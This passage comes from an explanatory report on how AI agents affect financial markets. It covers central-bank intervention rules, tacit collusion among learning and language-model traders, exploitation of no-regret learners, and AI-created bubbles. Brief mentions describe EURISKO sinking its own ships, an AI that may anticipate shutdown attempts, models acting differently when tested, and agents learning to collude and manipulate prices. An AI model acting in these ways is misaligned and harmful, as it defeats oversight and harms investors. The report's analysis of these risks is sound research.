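| No support | $92.00 | Sells | None |
| Fixed and public, at $95 | $99.20 | Keeps | $7,000 |
| Random, $92 to $95 | $98.60 | Keeps | −$500 |
| Officials decide | $95.60 | Sells | −$2,000 |

Letting officials use their judgement is the best defence against Flo here, because they can ask why the price fell. It doesn't stop the run, because the fund doubts that officials will act in time. To stop it, they would have to convince the fund that the chance of their acting in time was above about 56%.

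The random rule narrowly does best overall. If Flo could make $15,000 from each intervention, pushing the price down would pay under this rule too, and the authority would need a wider range of triggers. The rule also protects less against manipulation as a crisis develops, which is when the market most needs support. Once the price has fallen to $95 without an intervention, only three possible triggers remain, and Flo can expect to make $2,000 by pushing it down further.

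Every automatic rule in the table also depends on the authority being able to buy whatever funds want to sell. If it can take only a third of the bonds, then in a crash a fund that waited has a one-in-three chance of getting $98 and otherwise gets $80. Keeping the bond is then worth only $94.40, so the fund sells at $96 and the run returns, even though the support is public and automatic.

Lending against bonds is harder for Flo to exploit than buying them, because a loan does not raise the price by a predictable amount. That is a good reason to prefer the lending that Danielsson and Uthemann propose, but a bank that is sure of a loan may keep less cash and take more risk.

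The direct links could also give away the authority's plans. If its system suddenly asks 20 banks how they would react to bond purchases at $94, their agents learn that the authority is considering such purchases. The authority could hide its real questions among many false ones, but it would have to send the false ones constantly, including on quiet days.

### False alarms and shared blind spots

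A public agent has very few crises to learn from. Danielsson and Uthemann cite a database in which a typical developed country has a systemic crisis one year in 43. Over 430 years, that is 10 crisis years and 420 others. Even a warning system that caught 95% of crisis years and wrongly raised the alarm in 5% of the others would give about 9.5 correct alarms and 21 false ones. If it intervened at every alarm, more than two-thirds of its interventions would be mistakes.

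Each crisis also differs from the last. In 2008 the main danger came from risky mortgages inside complex securities, and nobody had an overview of that market. Much of the necessary data did not exist, and authorities could not legally combine some of the rest, so an AI engine would have had the same gaps in its data.

Expertise is also expensive. Danielsson and Uthemann cite a median salary of $901,000 in 2022 for data and AI specialists at US banks, though this probably reflects senior staff. They estimate that a high-performing private engine costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more. An authority could adapt an existing open model for much less, and Danielsson says in his slides that such models are only months behind the best. But he adds that they learn from much the same data as the leading commercial models, so an authority that uses one may share the weaknesses of the firms it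 supervises.

Shared weaknesses matter more for a supervisor than for a firm. When one official misjudges a bank, a colleague may judge the next one correctly, but a single AI engine would make the same mistake at every bank. If the banks use that engine too, their reports will agree with the supervisor's analysis, and officials may take the agreement as confirmation. Danielsson and Uthemann recommend using different engines from those of the firms and consulting several suppliers, though officials then have to decide which engine to rely on when the results differ.

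### Power and accountability

A public agent could also dominate the market it protects. A central bank can create money in its own currency, so its agent would not run out of funds as a private trader can. An agent rewarded for steady prices could earn its reward by buying whenever prices fell, even when bad news justified the fall. Traders would then make money by predicting what the agent would do, and prices would be a less accurate measure of what assets were worth.

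Danielsson and Uthemann give the older example of EURISKO, an AI system that won a naval wargame in the 1980s partly by sinking its own slowest ships so that the rest of the fleet could keep moving. Nobody had told it that this was unacceptable. A stability agent might similarly cut off a struggling bank to protect the others, a decision that a government would normally want to make itself.

Their earlier paper offers six criteria for deciding where authorities should use AI, including how much data exists, how clear the objective is and how serious a mistake would be. By these criteria, AI is well suited to fraud checks, where data is ample, the aims are clear and mistakes have small consequences. It is poorly suited to severe market turmoil, where data is rare, the aims are complex and mistakes have severe consequences. Yet they later propose an AI that would choose interventions in those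 conditions. They argue that human decisions will be too slow, but this does not make the AI's decisions any better.

In the worst crises, political leaders usually take charge, because a rescue may need new laws or large sums of public money. Switzerland, for example, used emergency powers to rescue Credit Suisse in 2023. A facility that lends automatically needs legal authority in advance, including limits on how much it may lend and to whom.

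Firms also need a way to challenge decisions. A human supervisor can explain a ruling in court and lose the job over a bad one, but an AI system may be unable to give reasons that a judge can follow, and the threat of dismissal has no effect on it. Keeping AI in an advisory role would help less than it seems to, because an official with two minutes and no other analysis will probably accept the advice. Over time the authority could become unable to work without the system, and switching it off might then look riskier than leaving it on. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, adds that AI may anticipate attempts to shut it down.

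It is easiest to hold officials accountable for the simple lending facility, because before anyone borrows they can publicly defend the trigger, haircut and lending limit they chose. If an AI designed its own intervention, they could defend only the goal and spending limits they gave it.

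## Do trading agents learn to collude?

All four approaches would have to deal with collusion if trading agents learn it. In the two-trader market described earlier, each agent knows that an asset is worth 12 more than its price, and competition leads each to buy 4 units and earn 16. If they acted as a single buyer, they would buy 6 units in total, the quantity X that maximises their combined profit, X(12 − X). Each would then buy 3 and earn 18. Economists call this the cartel outcome.

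But each agent can do better by cheating. If one agent keeps to 3 units, the other's best order is (12 − 3)/2 = 4.5 units.

| First agent buys | Second agent buys | Price rise | First agent earns | Second agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| 4.5 | 3 | 7.5 | 20.25 | 13.5 |

An agent that breaks ranks gains 2.25 straight away, so it will hold back only if cheating costs it more than that later. Suppose both agents go back to buying 4 for good after any breach. With a discount factor of ρ, holding back for ever is worth 18/(1 − ρ), while breaking ranks is worth

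20.25 + 16ρ/(1 − ρ).

Holding back is worth more than breaking ranks when 18 > 20.25 − 4.25ρ, which is true when ρ is above about 0.53. At the ρ of 0.95 that Dou and colleagues used, holding back is worth 360 and breaking ranks about 324.

The threshold rises slowly as traders join, to 0.64 with five and 0.74 with nine. Software that trades many times a day barely discounts the next trade, so impatience probably won't prevent collusion. Detecting how much others trade is a bigger obstacle. In the small market, an agent that bought 3 and saw the price rise by 7.5 can work out that the other bought 4.5, but in a real market, orders from many other people also move the price.

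Researchers usually measure the result with a collusion index:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit).

The index is 0 under competition and 1 for a full cartel. In the two-trader market, a profit of 17 gives an index of 0.5. The index can make small gains look large, since a full cartel raises profits in this market by only 12.5%. It also doesn't show why profits are high.

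### From pricing to trading

The best-known early evidence came from product pricing, not trading. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and three co-authors published experiments in which Q-learning agents set prices for competing firms. The agents learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish a rival that undercut them. Tran and Yu later repeated the experiment and forced one firm to cut its price. The other firm responded with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the first firm lost money by cutting.

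Each firm in that game could see its rival's price, and nothing happened at random. Dou and colleagues tested whether agents could learn to collude when they see only a price that others also influence. In each period, participants trade a new short-lived asset, such as an option about to expire. Two learning agents know what it will pay. Noise traders place random orders, and a third group of investors ignores the news and buys when the price is below its long-run average. A market maker sets the price from the total of the agents' and noise traders' orders, using what it has learned from the last 10,000 periods.

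Each agent observes the asset's current and previous values and the previous price, but not the other agent's orders. It chooses among 15 order sizes, from slightly below the cartel order to slightly above the competitive one. With 10 possible asset values and 31 price levels, its table has 46,500 entries. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each set of conditions. They ended a session only when no agent had changed its strategy for a million periods, which is partly why training could take billions of periods.

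When there was little noise, the index averaged about 0.75. Each agent earned about 54 per period, roughly 10% more than under competition, and the investors who ignored the news lost about 108. As noise increased, the index fell and then rose again. At a high noise level, the agents still earned about 54 each, but 20 of their combined profit came from the noise traders. The market maker broke even in both cases.

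An index of 0.75 is weaker evidence of collusion than it looks, because the agents could choose only from a narrow range of orders. The equivalent range in the two-trader market is 2.9 to 4.1 units, and two agents picking from it at random would score about 0.68. The trained agents' behavior when the researchers disturbed them is better evidence.

A higher index also came with lower liquidity and with prices that carried less information and were further from the asset's value. In the two-trader market, an index of 0.75 corresponds to orders of 3.5 instead of 4, which raises profits by 9% but leaves the price 5 below the asset's value instead of 4. Dou and colleagues measure the information in prices by comparing the variance of informed orders with that of random ones. By that measure, the smaller orders reduce the information in prices by 23%. The harm to people who rely on accurate prices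 may therefore be larger than the agents' extra profit suggests.

### Punishment when noise is low

When noise was low, the agents developed a price-trigger strategy. They traded cautiously until the price moved further than cautious trading would explain, and then traded aggressively for a while.

Nobody programmed the agents to do this. They learned it in stages. At first both mostly acted at random, and large orders earned the most against a random opponent. As they explored less, both agents placed large orders all the time, so their profits fell, and so did the table entries for large orders. Through occasional experiments, they then learned that small orders earned more in periods that followed a moderate price move. Once both had learned this, their small orders kept price moves moderate, so small orders remained the best choice in the next period. Neither agent had any concept of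 a breach, but a breach still set off a spell of aggressive trading because large orders were still best after a big price move.

To test this, the researchers added an unexpected random order after training. An order of 0.25% of an agent's usual size had no effect on average. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all made the agents trade more aggressively in the next period, by similar amounts. The theory of price triggers predicts this pattern of a fixed response once a threshold is crossed. The researchers also forced one agent to place a larger order for a single period. That agent gained and its rival lost, but in the next period both traded aggressively and lost.

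The response to the random orders continued more weakly for a second period. This matters because one period of punishment may not be enough to deter cheating. In the two-trader market, with ρ at 0.95, an agent that gains 2.25 by cheating loses only 1.90 from one period of competition, but 3.71 from two.

The most convincing test removed the previous price from the information the agents received. Without it, the agents could not learn to punish, and the index fell to zero. This also answers the worry about the narrow range of orders, because the same range allowed a competitive result.

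### Caution when noise is high

When there was a lot of noise, the agents could not use the price to monitor each other. They still ended up trading cautiously because of a flaw in how they learned. Dou and colleagues call this flaw over-pruning, since the agents discard aggressive orders that are profitable.

Suppose random orders move the price in the two-trader market up or down by 10, with equal probability, and the other agent buys 3. An order of 4.5 then earns 65.25 or loses 24.75, for an average of 20.25. An order of 3 is less exposed to these price moves and averages 18. With a learning rate of 0.01, and ignoring later profits, six losses in a row lower an agent's estimate for the larger order from 20.25 to about 17.6. That is below 18, so the agent switches to buying 3. It then rarely tries the larger order, so the estimate stays too low.

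Good luck has no such lasting effect. Six good results in a row raise the estimate to about 22.9, but the agent then keeps placing the order, and ordinary results soon bring the estimate back down. A wrong estimate therefore lasts only if it is too low, which happens most often with large orders because their results vary the most. If both agents underestimate large orders, both earn more than they would by competing.

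When Dou and colleagues forced a breach in these conditions, the other agent did not react at all. The agent that had traded more made a profit from it and then went back to its old order. Other changes also had different effects on the two kinds of restraint:

| Change | Low noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|
| More noise | Index falls | Index rises |
| More weight on future profit | Index rises | Almost no effect |
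| More traders | Index falls from four traders upwards | Index falls |

A regulator could therefore make things worse by choosing the wrong remedy. Limiting an agent's memory would make punishment harder, but Dou and colleagues warn that it could also increase over-pruning.

### Whether caution counts as collusion

Dou and colleagues call both results collusion. Their definition requires only that the agents earn more than under competition and that each could make a quick gain at the others' expense. Tran and Yu also require enforcement, so they would not count over-pruning.

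One study tested whether trading agents punish a rival that breaks from collusive trading. The test copied a running market and forced one agent in the copy to trade more aggressively. All random events stayed the same, so any difference in the rival's behaviour had to come from the breach. The Q-learning traders' order sizes had already moved 86% of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. The rival still did not respond, and the agent forced to break away gained 23% of a period's competitive profit. Agents that cared only about the current period traded even more cautiously, although future punishment could not have deterred them.

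The two studies disagree less than this suggests, and mostly about the word "collusion". Tran and Yu's market had no investors who ignore the news, and in such markets Dou and colleagues also found over-pruning and no punishment. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word more strongly, because the abstract of Dou and colleagues' paper rules out any agreement, communication or intent. That may matter in court, but investors on the other side of the trades lose the same amount whatever the behavior is called.

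The distinction does matter for predicting how long the restraint will last. An over-cautious agent earns less than it could (18 instead of 20.25 in the example above), so the firm that owns it has a reason to improve how it learns. Tran and Yu report that the bias disappears when the agent also updates its estimates for orders it did not place, using what those orders would have earned. Restraint backed by punishment is more durable because a firm that abandons it alone ends up worse off.

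### Learning market makers

Learning errors can also keep a market maker's prices high. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025) had two Q-learning agents quote selling prices to a million clients, one after another, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. Each client bought from the cheaper agent if the price was below what the asset was worth to her. If the quotes were equal, the agents split the sale. The agents could not base a quote on past prices, so they could not punish each other.

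The agents cut their prices at first but stopped well above the competitive level, at which they would have made no profit on average. *AI Trading Algorithms Can Make Markets Less Competitive* (HEC Paris, 2026), the researchers' own summary, reports that the final price was sometimes almost twice the competitive one.

They stopped because the benefit of undercutting becomes harder to detect as prices fall. If two agents both charge 4 more than the asset is worth on average, and the client always buys, each earns 2. An agent that cuts its markup to 3.9 gets the whole sale and earns 1.9 more. When both charge a markup of 0.4, a cut to 0.3 gains only 0.1. The asset's value is as unpredictable as before, so the agent needs about 360 times as many trials to notice the benefit. By then it has almost stopped exploring. HEC Paris says that reaching competitive prices could take billions of trades,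 and real markets would change long before then.

Colliard and colleagues found that a firm has little reason to let its agent explore for longer. Exploring means quoting prices that may lose money, and an agent that discovers the benefit of undercutting eventually causes its rival to cut prices too. So the argument that firms will correct their agents' mistakes is weaker for market makers than for the over-cautious traders.

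Adding competitors did bring prices down, because an agent that ties with several others gets a smaller share of each sale and gains more by undercutting them. Colliard and colleagues point to a similar pattern in Canadian shares, where liquidity kept improving as more high-frequency market makers entered, although in standard theory adding competitors beyond two should make no difference. This is some of the only evidence here from an actual market, but it doesn't show that the firms used learning agents, and additional competitors might improve a market for other reasons.

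Other ways of learning can lead to competitive prices. Onger and Foscari (2026), in *Equilibria and Learning in Competitive Market Making*, studied market makers whose algorithms have no internal regret. Roughly, this means that over a long period, an agent could not have earned noticeably more by replacing every use of one quote with another. They proved that, under certain conditions, these agents' average quotes approach the competitive ones as the minimum price step shrinks. The competitive spread widens in proportion to the asset's volatility, so a regulator that saw spreads double on a turbulent day could easily mistake this for collusion.

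### Language-model traders

Language models have learned about cartels from their training data, so they could in principle collude without millions of practice trades. Tran and Yu tested 13 models in trading and pricing markets. Each trading prompt contained the results of the last 30 periods, the model's own notes and the goal of maximising its total profit. The trading prompts did not mention competition or collusion.

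No model punished a rival in the trading market unless the researchers had told it to. GPT-5.5 traded at almost exactly the competitive level. The small open model Qwen3-8B hardly adjusted its orders to the market's liquidity. On an index based on order size, it scored −5.10 in an illiquid market (far more aggressive than competition). It scored 1.37 in a very liquid one (more cautious than a full cartel), so someone who saw only that market would have reported a cartel.

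The models' messages were also misleading. When Qwen3-8B traders could send each other one message per period, about 80% of the messages proposed acting together. But no trader threatened the others, and none responded when one deviated from the group. A supervisor reading the messages would have found something close to an attempted agreement, but it had no effect on trading.

GPT-5.2 behaved differently in the pricing game, matching the whole cut when its rival lowered its price by 10%. A firm maximising its current profit would have followed only about 37% of the cut. Even so, prices reached cartel-like levels in just two of eight sessions. The model mentioned price wars or retaliation in its notes in 46% of responses. Some of the open models also wrote about price wars but never started one.

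Further training can teach a model to punish price cuts without anyone intending it. Tran and Yu trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to set prices against a rival that often undercut it. The model learned to match the cuts because doing so earned more. When it then met a copy of itself, both charged high prices, and in four of nine training runs a 10% price cut was unprofitable because the other copy matched it. Copies trained instead against a rival that always repeated the model's last price could not be told apart from the first pair by their prices. They also earned about the same, roughly 1.5 times the competitive profit, but they did not punish price cuts.

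Other researchers have found more coordination. Tran and Yu cite Agrawal and co-authors (2025), who found that language-model agents coordinated in auctions where both buyers and sellers name prices, and Keppo and co-authors (2026), who found less collusion among agents that differed from one another. But Tran and Yu point out that most such studies measure only prices, quantities or profits, and their own results show that these measures can be unreliable. They tested several OpenAI models but no leading models from other developers. Since the only prompted model that punished used high reasoning effort, it would be unwise to assume that stronger models will behave like weaker ones.

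### Simulated markets and real ones

*Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024) notes that researchers do not agree on whether collusion emerges naturally among independent agents. Much of the doubt concerns how closely the simulations resemble real trading. In slides discussing the study by Dou and colleagues, the economist Hao Yang asked whether firms really train agents for so long, whether they have enough data, and what happens when market conditions vary.

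Firms can do the long training in a simulator, as they often do already. But the two agents in the main experiments learned together from start to finish. Rival firms would train their agents separately, against whatever opponents each firm had built, and the agents would first meet in the market. Punishment works only if both sides have learned compatible responses. In Tran and Yu's experiments, pricing agents had compatible responses when they first met, but only in some runs and between copies of the same model. Compatible responses are more likely if many firms buy their agents from one supplier. Over-pruning does not depend on the rival's behaviour, so an agent could bring it from the simulator into the market.

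The small number of agents in the simulations is a weaker objection. Dou and colleagues tested up to nine agents, and the index was lower in the larger groups. But some real markets are about as concentrated as the simulated ones. In the London races, for example, six firms won 82% of the races.

A new rival is more of a problem for the agents. Suppose the two traders in the small market have settled on 3 units each, and a third trader arrives that knows the asset's value. Its best order is (12 − 6)/2 = 3 units. The price now rises by 9, and each trader earns 9, the same as under full competition among three traders. If the first two agents do not respond to the newcomer, its arrival removes the whole gain from collusion. The experiments did not test a late arrival like this, because they added traders at the start of training.

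More advanced algorithms could make collusion less likely or more likely. Better learning removes over-pruning, and Tran and Yu cite pricing experiments in which neural-network agents behaved more competitively than Q-learners. But Dou and colleagues found that the punishment grew stronger when their agents could use more past prices and orders. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) looks for such behaviour in neural-network agents that raise each other's costs by selling the same asset. Dou, Goldstein and Ji found that agents able to plan ahead can learn to manipulate prices together.

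Changing markets probably make punishment less stable. In the simulations of Dou and colleagues, the asset's value and the random orders came from the same distributions for millions of periods, whereas real noise can change within an hour. When Tran and Yu changed only the units, multiplying all prices by ten, two of seven pairs of trained pricing agents stopped keeping prices high, as did all three pairs trained by another method. Mistakes from learning can be more persistent. Colliard and colleagues trained agents as market makers, then changed the asset's volatility, which affects how much market makers lose to better-informed clients. The agents soon raised their prices when volatility rose, but left them unchanged when it fell.

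Agents that learn to be too cautious, or to quote prices that are too high, therefore seem a more plausible risk in real markets than agents that punish one another. Excessive caution and high prices arise from noisy results and limited exploration, which firms can't easily avoid. Punishment also requires a price clear enough to reveal a breach, compatible training and a stable set of rivals.

### Goldstein's reply

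Goldstein answers the doubts about realism by comparing these experiments with experiments on people. People may act differently in a laboratory than when trading at work, but AI agents are unlikely to, because they "do not know the difference between the two". He concludes that the results are quite credible as a guide to AI's effects on real markets.

Goldstein is right about the simplest agents. A Q-learner has only its table and the numbers it receives, so it would behave the same way in a real market that supplied the same numbers. But his reply does not address the main question, which is whether a real market would supply them. The form of restraint that develops depends on the level of noise and on how much trading comes from investors who ignore the news, and a new rival or a different training partner can remove that restraint.

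The reply is weaker still for language models. Some models already behave differently when tested, as Breeden noted. They also respond to details with no economic meaning. When Tran and Yu added the line "Reference price: 1.34." to the prompt, 12 of 19 trained models adopted that price instead of the one they had learned.

### Data that would settle the question

Goldstein acknowledges that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms. An exchange or regulator could collect this data by requiring firms to label every order with the agent and software version that placed it. The London study shows that a regulator can already obtain the order messages, including failed attempts to trade.

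Profits and spreads would not be enough to establish collusion, even with labels. Researchers would need to see how other agents respond when one trades more aggressively for a reason unrelated to the market. Software updates and outages provide some natural cases. A regulator could get clearer evidence by asking a firm to increase its agent's order slightly at randomly chosen moments, then comparing rivals' responses with their responses to ordinary orders.

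If rivals respond to the firm's larger orders by trading more aggressively, and the firm then loses more than it gained, the rivals are enforcing restraint. If rivals do not respond and the larger orders keep earning more, the agents are probably too cautious. If the larger orders earn less from the start, the market was already competitive.

The comparison also has to allow for how agents respond to rivals under ordinary competition. In the two-trader market, a competitive agent that expects its rival to go from 4 units to 5 cuts its own order to 3.5, while a punishing agent would buy more. Punishment is harder to identify when agents set prices. In Tran and Yu's pricing game, a firm that cares only about current profit still matches 29% to 44% of a rival's price cut, so only a larger response suggests punishment.

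Such a test could be fairly small. Suppose punishment raises a rival's next order by 1 unit, and that order normally varies with a standard deviation of 5. To have an 80% chance of detecting the response, researchers would need about 390 enlarged orders and 390 ordinary ones for comparison. An active agent might place that many in a day, but the test would take much longer if punishment were rare or came only after large breaches.

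Supervisors could also test copies of the agents in a copy of the market, as Tran and Yu did. That would avoid disturbing real trading and allow much larger breaches. But several rival firms would have to hand over working copies of their agents, and the copied market would need realistic noise. Supervisors would still need to run tests in the real market to check that the copies behaved like the originals.

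## Can a stronger agent exploit weaker ones?

When two equal agents compete in the two-trader market, each buys 4 units and earns 16. Suppose a program that always buys 6 units per period replaces one of them. The other agent still learns from its profits, and its best reply is to buy (12 − 6)/2 = 3 units. Once it learns to buy 3, the price rises by 9 and each unit earns 3, so the fixed program earns 18 and the learner earns 9.

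Any other order would earn the learner less, but it still loses nearly half its profit because it adapts and its rival doesn't. Economists call the fixed program the leader and the learner the follower. If the leader buys x, the follower buys (12 − x)/2 and the leader earns x(12 − x)/2, which reaches its maximum of 18 when x is 6. This maximum is called the leader's Stackelberg value, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg.

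This fits the definition of domination, because the follower had time to adapt and still loses. Yet the market as a whole works slightly better. The price now ends 3 below the asset's worth instead of 4, and the sellers lose 27 instead of 32. A supervisor that checked only price accuracy would see an improvement.

The improvement may not last. If each trader spends 10 per period on data and staff, an equal competitor makes 6 after costs, but a follower loses 1 and will eventually leave. The leader, now trading without a competitor, still buys 6, and the price ends 6 below the asset's worth, which is less accurate than before the leader arrived.

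Becoming the leader also lowers the fixed program's profit at first. While the learner is still buying 4, the fixed program earns only 12, which is 4 less than under equal competition. Afterwards it earns 2 more, so the lead has to last at least twice as long as the learning did to make up the loss. The learning may be slow, because the learner gains only 1 per period by cutting its order from 4 to 3, and random price moves can easily hide that gain. The leader also has to pass up quick profits. Once the learner buys 3, the leader could earn 20.25 by ordering 4.5, but the learner would then learn to buy more and the leader would lose its advantage.

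Even a one-line program can lead a far more sophisticated agent, as long as the program never reacts. The agent's obvious defence is to stop reacting too. Against a rival that always buys 4, the program keeps earning 12, and its owner would do better to switch to 4 as well. But if both owners insist on 6, neither earns anything.

Adding competitors works fairly well against collusion, but it doesn't remove the leader's advantage. With five followers, the leader earns 6 and each follower earns 1, whereas six equal traders would each earn about 2.9.

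### What a learner can guarantee

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) works out how much a planner can gain when it knows that its rival is learning. The paper assumes that the learner's algorithm has a common guarantee called no regret. Regret is the difference between what the learner earned and what it would have earned by repeating its best single action throughout. If a learner made 8,500 over 1,000 periods and would have made 9,000 by always buying 3, its regret is 500, or 0.5 per period. An algorithm is no-regret if its regret per period shrinks towards zero over time, whatever the other player does.

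Several simple algorithms have this guarantee, but ordinary Q-learning does not. The over-cautious traders described earlier bought 3 when 4.5 would have earned more, and they have a regret of 2.25 per period for as long as they keep buying 3.

A no-regret learner still can't avoid becoming a follower. Deng and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, a planner can get at least very close to the leader's profit against any no-regret learner, without knowing which algorithm the learner uses. In the two-trader market, the planner only has to keep buying 6.

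A planner can sometimes get more. Many popular no-regret algorithms are "mean-based", meaning they nearly always choose the action with the best total record so far. A planner can build up a misleading record and then exploit it. The game below follows an example by Deng and colleagues, with 0.1 in place of a number that they let shrink towards zero.

| | Learner plays A | Learner plays B | Learner plays C |
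|---|---|---|---|
| Planner plays X | Planner 0, learner 0.1 | Planner −2, learner −1 | Planner −2, learner 0 |
| Planner plays Y | Planner 0, learner −1 | Planner −2, learner 1 | Planner 2, learner 0 |

The leader's profit in this game is zero. The planner wants to play Y while the learner plays C, but a learner that expects Y more than half the time will choose B, and the planner then loses 2.

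Over 1,000 rounds, however, the planner can do much better by changing its behaviour halfway:

1. For 500 rounds it plays X. The learner's record for A climbs to 50, the record for B falls to −500 and the record for C stays at zero. The learner plays A, and the planner earns nothing.
2. The planner switches to Y. The record for A now falls by 1 each round and reaches zero after 50 rounds.
3. For the last 450 rounds, C has the best record. B is now the better choice, but its record has to climb all the way back from −500. The learner plays C, and the planner earns 2 each time, or 900 in total.

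The learner ends with zero. Playing B or C throughout would also have earned zero, and playing A throughout would have lost 450. Its regret is therefore zero, so the guarantee held even though the planner averaged 0.9 per round. A trading agent could do something similar by behaving harmlessly for months and then changing its strategy while its rivals' records are out of date.

### A stricter guarantee

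No-swap-regret learning closes this gap. For each action, it compares the learner's payoff in the rounds where it chose that action with what another action would have earned in those same rounds. The learner above played C for 450 rounds in which B would have earned 1 each time, so its swap regret is at least 450. A no-swap-regret learner would have moved to B much sooner. The market makers that Onger and Foscari studied have a slightly weaker version of this guarantee.

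Deng and colleagues proved that a planner cannot get more than the leader's profit from such a learner in the long run. In the rounds when the learner plays C, for example, C must be close to the best reply to the planner's average behaviour in those rounds. The leader's profit is by definition the most a planner can make when the learner gives its best reply, so the planner cannot make more than that on average in any such group of rounds.

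Ordinary no-regret learning is enough when the learner has only two actions, because the two guarantees are then equivalent, or when the game is constant-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. Little trading fits either case. An agent that can buy, sell or wait already has three actions, and the two-trader market is not constant-sum because the traders' profit comes from the sellers.

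Even the stricter guarantee does not make the two agents equal. In the two-trader market, a no-swap-regret learner still ends up buying 3 and earning 9. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) adds that the protection can take a very long time to work, and that games with private information or several moves in sequence need stronger conditions. Financial markets have both features.

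A learning rule that limits a planner's gain can also help the planner reach that limit. A planner that doesn't know its rival's payoffs has to discover how the rival responds. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes games in which this takes exponentially many rounds against one mean-based learner, but far fewer against a no-swap-regret learner, whose stricter rule limits the planner's gain.

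Facing several learners at once can be harder for the planner. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the planner earns less than the leader's profit, because the learners do not settle on the replies the leader expected. The leader with five followers may therefore earn less than 6 in practice.

### Shaping a rival

Opponent shaping, which Hall warned about, means influencing what a rival learns. It can be profitable even in the two-trader market. An agent that buys 5 instead of 4 earns 15 instead of 16, so an agent that considers only the current period won't do it. But a rival that replies to the last order it saw will then cut its own order to 3.5. If the first agent then goes back to buying 4, it earns 18, so it has given up 1 in one period to gain 2 in the next.

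The planner's switch from X to Y did the same thing over a longer period. Deng and colleagues point out that a mean-based learner's next action depends almost entirely on its running payoff total for each action. A planner that can estimate those totals can predict the learner and steer it. The paper leaves open how to compute the best plan in general, so a planner may know that it can exploit a rival without knowing the most profitable way to do it.

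Shaping can also teach a rival to compete less aggressively, which leads to the tacit collusion described in the previous section. An agent that cooperates with its rival can therefore be worse for the public than one that dominates it.

### Paying a rival to stay out

Payments give an agent another way to change what its rival learns. In the leader's market, the leader buys 6 and the follower earns 9. The leader could instead offer the follower 10 for buying nothing. The payment adds to the follower's reward, so the follower can respond to it without understanding the offer. Its estimate of the reward for buying nothing rises to 10, which is more than any order earns, so it stops trading. The leader then makes 36 alone and keeps 26 after the payment.

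| Arrangement | First agent earns | Second agent earns | Sellers lose | Final price below true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal competition | 16 | 16 | 32 | 4 |
| Leader and follower | 18 | 9 | 27 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 18 | 18 | 36 | 6 |
| Leader pays follower to stay out | 26 | 10 | 36 | 6 |

The payment makes both agents better off than they were as leader and follower, but the weaker agent still earns much less than it did as an equal competitor. The sellers do as badly as they would under a full cartel. A rule that protected only the weaker agent might allow the deal, because that agent accepted it and gained from it.

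This is still theory, because the agents in the collusion experiments had no way to pay each other. In a real market, a transfer between two rival firms would look highly suspicious, but one agent could also pay another by trading with it at prices slightly bad for itself. A supervisor would have to look for an agent that keeps losing money to the same counterparty and avoids competing with that counterparty elsewhere.

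### Creating bubbles for trend-followers

Positive-feedback investors buy because a price has risen and sell because it has fallen. They are easy to predict, and in their second study Dou, Goldstein and Ji tested whether learning agents would exploit them.

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a simulated market with three main groups. A few informed speculators know about changes in an asset's value, trend-followers react to price changes, and arbitrageurs trade against wrong prices, but only up to a limit. The speculators are reinforcement-learning agents with a planning module, which helps them anticipate how an order now will affect the market later. The agents in the first study could only react to past results.

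A small example shows where the money comes from. Good news raises a share's value from $100 to $102, and every 1,000 shares bought or sold moves the price by $1:

1. Two speculators buy 2,000 shares each. The price goes from $100 to $104, and they pay $102 on average.
2. Trend-followers see the rise of $4 and buy 4,000 shares. This takes the price from $104 to $108, and they pay $106 on average.
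3. The speculators sell their 4,000 shares. The price falls back to $104, and they receive $106 on average.

The speculators make $16,000. The trend-followers paid $106 for shares worth $102, so they lose $16,000. If arbitrageurs had been able to sell 4,000 shares while the trend-followers were buying, the price would have stayed at $104 and the speculators would have made nothing.

Dou gives two reasons why this plan is harder to coordinate than ordinary collusion. First, once the price has reached $108, each speculator wants to sell before the other. In the example, the first to sell 2,000 shares gets an average of $107 per share and the second gets $105, a difference of $4,000 in total. Both know this in advance, so the plan tends to fail just before it becomes profitable. Second, punishment is weak. If one speculator refuses to buy at the start, no large bubble forms, and the other has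 little means of punishing it.

When trend-following was strong, the planning agents learned to create bubbles together and then sell together, without communicating. They used a more complicated version of the price-trigger strategies from the first study. They also pushed prices too low before buying back. Goldstein reports that neither competitive traders nor the simpler learning agents behaved this way. He thinks regulators may have more reason to worry about this behavior than about collusion, because it makes prices more volatile as well as less accurate.

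Speculators have long been able to profit like this. In 1990 the economists De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann showed that rational traders may amplify the price moves that trend-followers react to. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) derives a similar result for learning agents that trade with an automated market maker, a program that sets prices by a formula. Dou, Goldstein and Ji's new finding is that several agents learn to coordinate such a difficult plan.

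The effect may be smaller in practice, because a trend-following fund that kept losing money this way would probably follow trends less, and the bubbles would shrink. The experiment also gave the agents a planning module, which not every AI trader has. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) tested language-model agents in prediction markets where they traded in a fixed order and could hide what they knew until their last turn. No agent revealed more on that turn, although it had nothing left to gain from hiding information and its instructions were to maximise its current and future payoffs. The study concludes that the agents could not plan ahead. But models are improving quickly, so this result could soon be out of date, and a firm can always add a separate planner.

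Initial theoretical work suggests that humans may still have an advantage over AI agents in many cases, according to the slides for Goldstein's talk (2026). Humans may know things that are not in the market data, whereas AI agents are better at learning from prices.

### Moving a benchmark

A benchmark is a published figure, such as a share index or an interest rate, that determines what other contracts pay. Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, note that the data behind benchmarks often comes from parties with an incentive to manipulate them. The best-known case is the London Interbank Offered Rate (Libor), an interest rate calculated from banks' own reports. A scandal over its manipulation began in 2011.

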